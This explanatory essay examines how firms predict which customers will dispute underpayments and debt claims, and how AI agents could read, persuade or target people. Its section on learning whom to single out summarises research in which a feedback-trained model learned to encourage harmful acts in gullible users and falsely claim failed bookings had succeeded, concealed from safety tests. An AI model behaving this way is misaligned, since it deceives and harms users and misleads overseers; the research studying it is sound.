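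More than 400,000 Americans complained to the Federal Trade Commission about debt collection in 2025, and the rate per person was three times that of 2024, according to FOX6's *Debt collection calls spiked in 2025*. Some of the increase may be because people have become more likely to complain. Total complaints to the CFPB, on all subjects, rose from roughly 3 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025 (CFPB (2026)). These figures don't include people who paid a debt they didn't owe and never complained.

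### Lists of people who have sued

The simplest contest score records only whether someone has sued a collector before. In 2009, WebRecon sold collectors a product called Litigant Alert for $1,595. The product identified "overly-litigious debtors" with a history of suing collection agencies, according to Consumerist's *Debt Collectors Will Stop Calling If You Sue Them* (2009).

insideARM's *WebRecon Launches State Lawsuit Service*, a company press release, describes WebRecon's database as covering lawsuits under the FDCPA, other federal laws on credit reports, phone calls and lending, and similar state laws. Clients could search for a person by name, location or social security number. According to the release, creditors and collection firms use the company's services to "easily segregate predictably litigious consumers from their databases".

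A collector can compare such a list with all its accounts at once. In another 2009 release, carried by insideARM, WebRecon offered to check up to 5 million people per firm for free, and said nearly 1,000 new litigants were appearing every month. The collector can then close the flagged accounts, stop phoning those people or have a lawyer review each contact. Consumerist took the list to be of people collectors should "leave alone", but WebRecon's word "segregate" could mean any of these measures.

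Companies that make marketing calls can buy similar lists. The vendor DNC.com advertises *Litigator Insights*, which removes frequent plaintiffs from call and text lists. An earlier page for the product, *Litigator Scrub*, says the vendor updates its list in real time from court documents.

The vendor presents this as a way to comply with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), and says that some plaintiffs "target and entrap" companies. The act lets people sue without proving harm, for $500 per unlawful call or text, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Twenty unlawful texts to one person could cost a company between $10,000 and $30,000. The compliance argument is somewhat persuasive for marketing, because professional plaintiffs exist and a person loses nothing when a company stops sending them advertisements.

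The case for screening out people who are likely to sue is weaker in debt collection. A list based on court records can't easily distinguish a professional plaintiff from a woman who sued once because a collector kept phoning her employer. If the collector drops her account but keeps phoning other people's employers, it has removed the person most likely to stop the practice. A collector could also reduce its risk of being sued by obeying the law on every call, although it would still have to pay to defend itself against baseless lawsuits.

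The evidence on these lists belongs in the "advertised by vendors" grade. The vendors state the lists' purpose unusually plainly, but they are the only source for the claim that collectors use them, and they don't show what happened to the people listed. The lists also miss anyone suing for the first time. WebRecon counted 458 new FDCPA lawsuits in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. A collector would need a statistical model to predict the first-time plaintiffs in those cases.

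### Automated collectors

Collectors can also vary who makes the call, or have software make it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared human and AI callers at a large Chinese online lender, using cases from 2021 and 2022 that they followed for at least a year. The AI spoke in a recognizably synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and gave scripted replies. If a borrower denied having a debt, it asked them to think back over their borrowing. If a borrower yelled or complained about the calls, it generally ended the conversation.

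The lender ran a randomized test on borrowers with larger debts who had fallen behind for the second time. The AI called half of them until the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over. Humans called the other half throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

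The lender also permanently assigned the AI nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that limit. The AI had collected 9 points less after a month and about 5 points less after a year. Humans phoned two to four times as often during the first 25 days, so persuasion doesn't explain the whole gap. In the long run, the gap was only about 2 points for borrowers with high credit scores, who may have needed little more than a reminder.

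These results give a lender a reason to assign reluctant borrowers to human collectors and the rest to software. But a low credit score indicates trouble paying, not readiness to dispute the debt, and the experiments didn't test assigning borrowers by how likely they were to dispute.

Software may be better than staff at choosing which borrowers to call. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a Dutch experiment from 2020–21 with 7,839 borrowers. The same human agents made the calls in both groups, but an algorithm chose whom to call in one group and staff chose in the other. The algorithm's choices led to more repayments with fewer calls.

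The Chinese lender's scripted callers are well behind current language models. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a newer agent that helps customers catch up on overdue personal loans. Its best version raised customers' ratings by 40 points over the comparison version but still scored 23.6 points below expert human staff. On its *Debt collection* page, the vendor Parloa advertises 29.4 percent more payment commitments from AI agents that adapt to how a caller sounds. But commitments may be a poor guide to repayment, since Choi and colleagues found borrowers were less likely to keep a promise made to an AI.

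Researchers have gone further in adapting to individual debtors in simulations. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 real collection conversations to create 11,000 fictional debtors, each with a personality, an emotional state, some level of legal knowledge and eight possible tactics, including complaining. They trained an AI collector both to get a good repayment deal for the creditor and to be respectful and transparent. An agent trained only to get a good deal could learn to push harder on people who don't know the law. Training for respect and transparency should discourage this, but another language model judged those qualities, and the tests involved no real debtors.

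Most of the other models tested conceded too much in order to reach a deal. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier simulation study, also found that models conceded more than human negotiators.

A collector can also restrict what its software says. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a Thai voice agent that speaks only approved sentences and must confirm that it has reached the debtor before mentioning the debt. Training raised the number of test scenarios it handled correctly from 15 to 40 out of 43. A collector using such an agent would find it harder to vary its tone from person to person, but could still choose whom to call and whom to sue.

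### Lawsuits that nobody answers

Lawsuits bring in a large share of the money debt buyers collect. PRA Group, one of Encore's competitors, collected $483 million through the courts in 2025, or 48 percent of its core American cash collections, according to MarketBeat's *PRA Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the collector can ask for a *default judgment*, which it wins without a trial. Up to 82 percent of debt lawsuits end this way, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022). *One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) covers 2.2 million California court records from 2009 to 2020. Consumers took part in fewer than 10 percent of the cases, and creditors won a judgment in 57 percent.

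Some defendants don't answer debt lawsuits because they never receive the papers, and others because they know they owe the money. Answering is also difficult. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (2026) reports that answering in California costs at least $225 unless the court waives the fee, and that only about 5.5 percent of defendants there answer. The Debt Collection Lab found that 8.3 percent of Asian defendants in a California sample responded, compared with 4.8 percent of Hispanic defendants. A model that predicted who would respond could therefore lead a collector to sue Hispanic borrowers more often, even without using ethnicity as an input.

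For health coverage, nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. For debt lawsuits in Los Angeles, researchers have measured something close to this *uncontested error rate*, the share of unchallenged decisions that were nevertheless wrong. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students recheck 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers. They found that the court should have:

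- refused 4 percent outright, for example because the debt was too old or essential evidence was missing;
- reduced the amount in 10 percent;
- required corrections to the paperwork in 32 percent.

The 4 percent figure is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests a year, spending about four minutes on each. At that volume, a 4 percent rate would mean more than a thousand wrongful judgments a year. The audit checked the paperwork, not whether people owed the money. In Connecticut, which has stricter document rules, researchers found that none of 88 lawsuits by debt buyers met all the requirements, yet most still ended in default judgments, The Journalist's Resource reports.

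People who do take part can get better terms. Pew examined 400 cases from 2024 in Missouri and Connecticut that ended in agreements. Defendants negotiated a lower principal in 46 percent of the Missouri cases, with reductions of 20 to 38 percent, and in 43 percent of the Connecticut cases, with reductions of 20 to 30 percent. The sample excludes defendants who appeared in court but didn't reach an agreement. *Junk Justice*, Holland's older study of 4,400 lawsuits by debt buyers, found that people who said they would defend themselves without a lawyer did poorly, both in court and in settlements. A collector might therefore care more about which defendants will find a lawyer than about which will answer the lawsuit.

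The claim that collectors choose defendants who are unlikely to answer is only an inference. Encore Capital Group's *Form 10-K* (2026) mentions "proprietary scorecards for legal placements", but doesn't say that they predict who will answer a lawsuit, and ability to pay is a more obvious thing to score. Encore also generally sues people who have ignored its letters and calls, and they are probably less likely than others to answer a lawsuit. Its defendants could therefore be unusually unlikely to answer even if Encore never tried to predict who would.

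Predicting which defendants will answer a lawsuit would also add fairly little profit when so few do. Suppose a debt buyer files 1,000 lawsuits without the documents to prove its claims. Each lawsuit costs $300 to file, and a default judgment brings in $900 on average. If a defendant answers, the buyer loses the case and spends another $400. If 6 percent answer, the buyer makes $564,000 on the 940 who don't and loses $42,000 on the 60 who do, for a profit of $522,000. If it could predict perfectly who would answer, it could avoid suing those 60, but its profit would rise by only 8 percent. The buyer needs to know only that few people will object, as in Cigna's estimate of appeals.

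Collectors with good records may prefer that defendants come to court. Pew cites a CFPB analysis in which collectors recovered less of the original debt through default judgments than through other judgments, and research from Virginia in which 78 percent of attempts to take money from bank accounts yielded nothing. The difference in recovery may be because defendants who come to court have more money, but a collector that can prove its claim loses little by meeting them and could gain a payment plan. A score that predicts who will contest a suit would be most useful to a collector that can't prove the debt.

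## Who bears the cost and what markets lose

When a debt collector screens out people who have sued before, its other debtors lose someone who might have forced it to obey the law. In *Theory of the Nudnik*, Arbel and Shapira argue that whole markets can lose this kind of protection.

### The argument, premise by premise

Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Most customers let small losses go, but a few nudniks fight even when it isn't worth their time.
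2. A nudnik can cost a seller far more than the amount in dispute, through bad publicity, a regulator's attention or a lawsuit.
3. A seller that can't tell in advance who the nudniks are does best to treat everyone well.
4. Customer data lets sellers identify likely nudniks in advance.
5. Sellers can then buy off or avoid the nudniks, and lose their reason to treat everyone else well.

Suppose a restaurant chain could overcharge each of 10,000 customers by $4. Five of them are nudniks, and each would cost the chain $10,000 in lost business if it overcharged them. Overcharging everyone would bring in $40,000 and cost $50,000, so the chain charges the right price. If it could pick out the five and bill them correctly, it would gain $39,980 by overcharging the rest.

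The chain could manage this with a crude score. If it had to bill 1,000 customers correctly to be sure of including all five nudniks, it would still gain $36,000. In the earlier example of a thousand claims, targeting paid only if about 73 percent of those flagged were likely complainers, because each contest cost the firm just $200. When one complaint can do $10,000 of damage, the chain profits even if only half a percent of those it flags are nudniks. Missing a nudnik costs the chain more than flagging an ordinary customer. If it missed three of the five, it would gain only about $10,000, and if it missed four, it would lose $4.

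*Consumer Activism*, a companion essay (Arbel and Shapira 2019), supports the first step with a 2006 survey of retail customers, in which only 6 percent of those who had a problem told the firm about it. Longer contracts and bans on class actions discourage people who read the terms or sue for profit, but are less likely to discourage a nudnik who is angry about being cheated.

The third step is more doubtful, because a seller could treat everyone badly and pay off whoever complains. Arbel and Shapira think this is usually too risky, because the bad review may already be online, and journalists can find a lawsuit in court records even after the seller has settled it. They disagree with another law professor, Amy Schmitz, who emphasizes that firms already favour customers who complain.

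The low first offers on written-off British cars support Schmitz's argument, since insurers could raise an offer when the owner objected, without predicting who would. An objection over the phone stays private and does little to protect other customers, so they lose little if a firm uses a score to prevent the call. Arbel and Shapira's argument is more persuasive where the first sign of trouble is public or expensive, such as a lawsuit or a letter to a regulator.

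### What their examples show

Most of the real cases they cite involve a firm responding to a complaint that it had already received:

| Who | Grievance | What the seller did | Before or after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Edelman, Harvard Business School professor | A restaurant charged $4 more than its online menu | Refused to pay him $12 | After |
| Molly Katchpole, 22, bank customer | Bank of America planned a $5 fee on some debit cards | Dropped the fee after more than 300,000 people signed her petition | After |
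| Dave Carroll, country singer | United Airlines broke his guitar | Offered compensation after his song about it spread online | After |
| Hasan Syed, businessman | British Airways lost his father's luggage | Delivered the bag by hand and apologized, after he paid $1,000 to promote an angry tweet | After |
| Airbnb guests who tend to write bad reviews | None yet | Some hosts refused to rent to them | Before |

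Only the Airbnb hosts, an example Furth-Matzkin repeats from the *Nudnik* article, were predicting who would complain. They needed no model, since a guest's past reviews would be enough, and they avoided likely complainers instead of treating them better. On a companion web page, Arbel and Shapira add a honeymooning couple whom Expedia had misled about Russian visas, but that couple had already campaigned on social media, so Expedia didn't need to predict their complaint.

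The other cases are better evidence that one angry customer can change what a firm does, though some are stronger than others. Katchpole clearly helped other customers, because the bank dropped the fee for them too. Edelman's effect is harder to judge. Arbel and Shapira had someone call the restaurant five years later and found that its online prices were now correct, but it might well have updated them by then anyway. Most of the public anger was at Edelman, whom people thought petty. When Taylor Chapman posted a video of her abusive rant at Dunkin' Donuts staff over a missing receipt, she damaged only her own reputation. Publicity seems to hurt a firm mainly when other customers share the grievance.

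Prediction would have worked better against some of these people than others. Edelman had previously threatened to report a sushi restaurant to Boston's licensing board for rejecting his coupon, so a shared list of past complainers might have flagged him. The list could easily have missed Katchpole, because she campaigned against a Verizon fee only after her Bank of America campaign. If Bank of America had identified her anyway and waived her $5 fee, its other customers might have ended up paying it.

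Firms and courts lose information too. Furth-Matzkin notes that nudniks can alert senior managers to faulty products and poor service. A firm that placates them before they complain may not find out what is wrong. A machine-generated summary of the *Nudnik* article, which Arbel (2020) hosts on his website, also lists less informative online reviews and slower development of consumer law as losses. Complaint counts can also mislead regulators, as in the example of a thousand claims.

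### The reply that complainers were never typical

Furth-Matzkin accepts that nudniks can discipline sellers but doubts that everyone benefits equally. Her main objection is that sellers already favour people who complain, and these people tend to be richer and better educated. She interviewed a former clerk at an expensive rug shop that charged $100 for delivery. He sometimes waived the fee for customers who asked, and he remembered those customers as mostly white. Wealthy Black customers also bought rugs there, but he said they typically didn't ask.

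She also argues that the information nudniks produce mostly helps people who look for reviews and know how to judge them. Complainers may also want different things than other customers do. If a firm improves its product to suit them, everyone may have to pay more for changes that only a few wanted.

Arbel and Shapira anticipated some of this in their essay. They say that complainers come from many backgrounds, and that people who compare contracts or sue for profit are probably privileged too. They also question whether a complainer's privilege matters if the result helps everyone. Perhaps only somebody with Edelman's financial security could spend so long on a $4 overcharge.

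Whether complainers want what other customers want depends on the complaint. A business traveller who demands better wine on flights doesn't represent passengers in economy. But Edelman wanted a correct bill, as presumably every other diner did. Most disputes in insurance, health coverage and debt collection also involve something other customers want, since a firm either owes someone money or is demanding money from them. The objection that complainers are atypical is therefore weakest in the areas where contest scores could do the most harm.

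The objection about favouritism gets stronger once firms can predict complaints. A rich professor's fight over $4 also protects poorer diners if the restaurant can't tell who will object, but a restaurant that can tell would bill only him correctly. Prediction would remove the benefit that complainers provide to others but not the favours they receive, so Furth-Matzkin and the two authors she criticizes agree more than it first appears.

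Furth-Matzkin adds that sellers are unlikely to turn away their most valuable customers, even those who are nudniks. They would be more willing to refuse people who spend little or buy only once. A well-off complainer could then expect a favour while a poorer one is refused service.

### Who complains

Most of the studies that Furth-Matzkin cites on income and education find that richer and better-educated consumers are more likely to complain. In a 1975 survey covering 34 American cities, poorer households noticed problems with their purchases less often than richer ones and were less likely to complain about them. A study of more than 24,000 complaints to the Better Business Bureau in Wisconsin between 1994 and 2006 linked complaining to higher average household income and to finishing high school. In Hong Kong, researchers asked 225 hotel customers what they would do if one of the hotel's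 restaurants disappointed them. Almost 70 percent of those classed as complainers, based on what they said they would do, had a university degree, compared with 12 percent of the rest.

The evidence on age is less consistent. Furth-Matzkin describes complainers as typically young, and a study in twelve European countries found that older people were less likely to recognize a service failure or complain about one. But in a Canadian survey of more than 17,000 people, those who wrote to government or consumer agencies were mostly middle-aged. This may be because people who write to agencies differ from those who complain in shops.

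In the 34-city survey, Black households perceived problems at a rate of 15.4 percent, compared with 21.8 percent for white households, after accounting for income and social status. It seems unlikely that Black households were buying better products, so they probably noticed or reported fewer of the problems they had. White households also complained more within each social class. More recent data from California show that response rates to debt lawsuits also differ by ethnicity. Furth-Matzkin gives no comparable figures on language, although someone who can't easily read a denial letter would presumably struggle to contest it.

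Many of these surveys date from the 1970s, before people could complain from their smartphones. Easier complaining may have narrowed the gaps since then, or widened them if better-off people use the new channels more. The surveys also mostly describe ordinary complainers, while the two sides are arguing about persistent ones. In a footnote, Arbel and Shapira acknowledge that some research finds serial complainers more educated and affluent on average, but they want much more evidence before drawing conclusions from it. Ordinary complainers probably matter more for contest scores, because an insurer can expect a dispute over a roof from someone who isn't a persistent complainer.

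Formal appeals may follow a different pattern, because doctors and hospitals can file them for patients. A poor patient in a hospital with staff who handle appeals could be more likely to contest a denial than a richer patient whose doctor has no time to file one. If so, surveys of shoppers would be a bad guide to which patients an insurer would score as likely to appeal.

Even a large difference in complaining rates may have little effect on who loses money. Suppose 10 percent of customers who earn $150,000 a year would contest an underpayment, but only 5 percent of those who earn $30,000. A firm that predicts perfectly who would contest underpays everyone else by $300. The average loss is $270 in the richer group and $285 in the poorer one, because few people in either group would contest. But the loss is 0.18 percent of income for the richer group and 0.95 percent for the poorer one. In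 this example, the practice is regressive mainly because $300 is a larger share of a poorer household's income. Unequal complaining would matter more for large losses, which more people are likely to contest.

### Do quiet customers value their time more?

One defence of the practice is that people who don't complain would rather spend their time on other things. Shops treat customers unequally in a similar way when they offer coupons, since only people willing to spend time clipping them get the discount. On this view, a quiet customer has chosen to lose a little money to save time.

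The defence works only if quiet customers know about the loss and decide that complaining isn't worth their time. Arbel and Shapira cite a study of 149 dissatisfied customers who hadn't complained. Lack of time was the most common reason, but only about 21 percent gave it. About 20 percent cited unresponsive sellers, and about 17 percent cited their own personality, such as a dislike of confrontation. Because the study covered only dissatisfied customers, it leaves out anyone who never noticed a loss.

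The income figures don't fit the defence well either. Furth-Matzkin notes, in discussing how people search for products, that an hour is probably worth more to high earners. They should therefore complain less, but in her evidence they complain more. This isn't conclusive, since high earners may also get more out of an hour of complaining. A firm could test the defence by telling a random group of underpaid customers exactly what it owes them and letting them claim it with one click. If most of them still didn't claim it, the defence would be much more convincing.

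The comparison with coupons is also a poor one when a firm uses a contest score. People have to do something to get a coupon's discount, but the homeowner with the high score got her $14,000 without disputing anything. The score does save both sides a pointless argument, but the insurer would prevent even more arguments by paying everyone what it owes.

### Do the profits lower other people's prices?

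Competition could force firms to spend what they make from quiet customers on attracting new ones. British insurers did use high renewal prices to fund cheap introductory offers, which gives some support to this defence of charging quiet customers more. Judging it requires data on how much of the extra revenue firms pass on, and to whom. The British regulator expected its new pricing rules and related measures to save customers money overall, which suggests it thought insurers were keeping part of what they earned on renewals.

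But even if firms pass on all the extra revenue, quiet customers can still lose. Suppose each policy costs an insurer $450 a year, and competition leaves it with no profit. New customers pay $400 for the first year. Half of all customers switch every year, and the other half switch every five years. To cover its costs, the insurer has to charge $525 at each renewal. The frequent switchers then pay $400 a year, while the others pay an average of $500 for the same cover. Furth-Matzkin quotes the law professor Jason Johnston making a similar point about complaints. When firms give benefits to customers who complain, he writes, "less-well-informed, or simply more acquiescent, consumers" pay for them.

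Some of the people who lose aren't customers. Carol, whose car another driver hit, never bought a policy from that driver's insurer. If it underpays her and uses the savings to cut premiums, she doesn't benefit unless she later buys a policy from it. The same goes for someone who pays a debt buyer money they didn't owe.

### Is it fair because anyone may complain?

A firm can also argue that it treats everyone by the same rule, because any customer is free to object. This would be a good defence if customers knew they could object, found it about equally easy to do so and got similar results when they did.

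Furth-Matzkin cites research showing that better-educated people knew more about where and how to complain, and that women, non-white buyers and less well-off buyers are more likely to feel bound by a standard contract, even though the fine print can be unenforceable. In the study of US airlines on Twitter, Black customers who complained were less likely to get a reply.

These differences can reinforce one another. People complain mainly when they expect it to work, as Furth-Matzkin points out, so those whom firms have ignored have less reason to try again. A contest score based on past complaints would then rate them as unlikely to complain and give the firm a reason to keep treating them worse.

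The rug shop could answer much of this objection with a sign saying it waives the delivery fee for anyone who asks. An insurer would find it much harder to be open about a contest score. If customers learned that a history of disputes got them better offers, more of them would dispute, and the insurer would soon have few customers it could underpay without a dispute.

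## What more capable AI agents change

Before making a decision, a firm with a contest score estimates who will object, using records that may be years old. An AI agent that talks to the customer could update that estimate after every message, and choose what to offer and how to argue for it. Firms already let AI handle many such conversations. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes AI that explains costs and manages after-sales problems in China, and reports rising frustration with it. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the FCA that financial firms increasingly use AI to sort incoming contacts, which can include analysing the customer's tone. Neither source describes a firm using tone to decide whom to underpay.

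### Reading the customer

Suppose an insurer's AI agent offers two homeowners $11,000 each for identical roof claims. One asks which clause of the policy allows the deduction for the roof's age, and the other apologizes for taking up so much time. The agent could guess from these replies which homeowner is more likely to object, even if it knew nothing about their past disputes.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether AI systems treat people differently because of how they write. Priest took complaints from the CFPB's public database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, which varied by the writer's age, education, social status and type of neighbourhood. The facts were supposed to stay the same. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other remedy or nothing.

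Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies. In the main test, on 1,000 new complaints, the share awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between styles. The systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to changes in style. Chance differences were also larger than the gaps between styles, since two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time.

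These results are reassuring about systems that have no reason to favour anyone, since Priest's systems were neither asked to predict who would object nor rewarded for paying less. But the gaps were larger where a model could recognize the intended style, so the text carried usable information about the writer. In most of the surveys Furth-Matzkin cites, more educated people also complain more. It would be a small extrapolation from this evidence to conclude that an agent could use a few messages to usefully predict how likely a customer is to contest a decision.

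Removing differences in writing style helps only sometimes. Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision. This shrank GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 percent and its status gap by 87 percent, but it reversed two of another system's gaps.

### Persuading people to accept

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and who could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Some debaters returned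 for coaching, which included a tool for practising against the AI, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

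The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting false claims.

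An insurer's AI agent could easily produce a long, confident explanation of why a roof is worth $11,000. Homeowners who don't know what a roof costs may be the easiest to convince, since the AI's persuasive advantage over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more).

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading makes little difference to a settlement if Carol, the injured driver, signs a release while the argument still convinces her.

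Tailoring the argument to each customer may help further. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 percent of the time when it had personal information about the other person. But the AI in Hackenburg's experiments beat experts mainly by supplying more information, so a firm might gain a good deal from using the same script for every customer.

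Evidence on bargaining over money is weaker. In the simulated debt negotiations, most models conceded more than they should have. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better against AI than the people they tested. *Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024) has several AI agents work together to persuade a person and measures whether that person takes a yes-or-no action, which is a little closer to accepting a settlement.

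Persuasion could still change which customers a firm gains by underpaying. In the earlier example, a firm that owes $1,000 should expect to spend less by paying in full than by offering $700 if the customer's chance of contesting is above 60 percent. Suppose that chance is 70 percent, but a patient, well-informed agent could persuade the customer enough to lower it to 50 percent. The $700 offer would then cost the firm $950 on average, so the firm would underpay a customer it would otherwise have paid in full. The 20-point drop is hypothetical, because nobody in these experiments was owed money.

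### Learning whom to single out

A firm might end up targeting quiet customers without intending to, and without building a score to predict who will contest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) how a model can learn similar targeting from its rewards.

Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

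Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. In the basic version, a gameable user's background included signs of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The result held without those signs, so the model could use other cues.

In another setting, which looks more like customer service, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

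Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in examples of safe behaviour during training. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
- They had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

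Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with 2 percent gameable users from the original. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful replies as being for the user's good.

The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point to a parallel study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to convince the raters that wrong answers were right. Raters are harder to target than customers, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

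Applying this to claims handling requires a further step. Suppose an insurer rewards its agent for keeping down the combined cost of payouts and contested claims. In the example of a thousand claims, telling the 100 likely complainers from the 900 others saves only $10 a claim, and the agent might never learn to do so in training from so small a difference.

Suppose the insurer worries about complaints and makes the agent treat each contest as if it cost $1,200 instead of $200. Underpaying everyone then counts as a cost of $887.50 per claim, and underpaying only the quiet group counts as $797.50. The gain from telling the groups apart grows from $10 to $90 per claim, but the 900 quiet people still get the low offer. A manager who added this penalty to protect customers could make targeting much easier for the agent to learn.

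To remove the incentive, the insurer would have to penalize underpayment whether or not anyone objects, which would require someone to check a sample of uncontested claims. The idea that a claims agent would learn to target people this way is extrapolated from Williams's simulations, but the experiments do show that a model can learn to treat a small, exploitable group differently without being told to.

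### Complaints that cost almost nothing to write

Many customers also use AI already, to write complaints. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes an analysis by Shin and Kim of more than 820,000 complaints to the CFPB. The share apparently written with a language model rose from nearly zero to about 5 percent after ChatGPT came out. *Generative complaints*, a British article, cites a later American estimate of 18 percent. That figure apparently comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), which analysed samples of up to 2,000 complaints a month. Both figures are statistical estimates based on the complaints' wording, because the CFPB doesn't record who used a chatbot.

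AI use now looks higher in some places. In a small sample of British cases, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of replies to its initial assessments. Kommersant (2026), summarizing a Guardian article, quotes a member of the Labour Party's correspondence staff who says half of the emails the party receives are written with some help from AI. Researchers have begun to call the wider problem "agentic flooding".

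Whether the complaints succeed is less clear. Reviews of Shin and Kim's work agree that complaints with signs of AI writing were more likely to win relief, but their figures differ. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports 56 percent against 37 percent for other complaints, while *Successive Training Stages* reports 42.9 percent against 36.4 percent. The reviews may be describing different versions of the study. Some of the gap may also exist because people who think of using a chatbot are already better at complaining.

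Shin and Kim's experiment avoids that problem. They had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints, and participants' ratings of how likely the complaints were to win compensation rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. But the participants weren't deciding whether to spend a firm's money.

Priest's results suggest that better writing will matter less once firms use AI to judge complaints, because the AI systems in the study responded far more to facts than to style. A chatbot would then help most by telling people which facts and documents to include. It could also tell them where to complain. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which presents a chatbot for Indian consumers, says that complaints in India often fail because they go to the wrong authority or don't meet legal requirements.

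Chatbots can also undermine a strong complaint. Couch-Friedman (2026), a travel ombudsman columnist, warns in *Using AI to write complaint letters?* that when travellers rely on AI, their complaints to airlines, hotels and cruise lines go wrong. Lipson advises Which? readers in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* to learn their rights from a reliable source before asking a chatbot to draft anything.

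American bank complaints have, on average, become less likely to end in a payment to the customer. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* examined nearly 177,000 complaints about current and savings accounts. At JPMorgan Chase, about 35 to 45 percent of complaints ended in a payment in the years after 2018, but the share has recently been below 15 percent. Most other large banks show a decline as well. The decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT, so AI-written complaints can't be the whole reason.

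### The load on ombudsmen and insurers

Complaint bodies in several countries report more work, and some of them blame AI:

| Body | Change in complaints | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 in 2025, up 54% | Partly AI tools that recommend the office |
| Property Ombudsman, UK | Up more than 50% in the first half of 2026, compared with 2024 | Awareness of rights, housing reform and AI |
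| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | 119,949 in the year to June 2026, up 19% | Mainly the cost of living |
| Financial Ombudsman Service, UK | 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025, a two-year low | A return to earlier levels |

The figures come from the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026), SMS Magazine's *AFCA complaints hit new record* (2026), and a Financial Ombudsman Service release (2026).

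The last row is a reason not to credit every increase to chatbots. But the British total also doesn't show a change in who brings the complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* reports that representatives brought 10 percent of the 53,600 cases in the second quarter of 2026, down from 45 percent a year earlier. More people now bring their own cases, perhaps because a chatbot can do part of what they used to pay a representative for. The service also says representatives have begun sending better-prepared cases, so other things were changing at the same time.

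AI also affects how much work each case takes. The Financial Ombudsman Service says AI can help people who struggle to write or who face a language barrier, and that clear submissions speed up its work. But it has also received submissions citing laws and past decisions that don't exist, which its staff have to check. In some types of case, heavy use of AI has made people less willing to accept an initial assessment, so more of them ask for a final decision. Some professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages.

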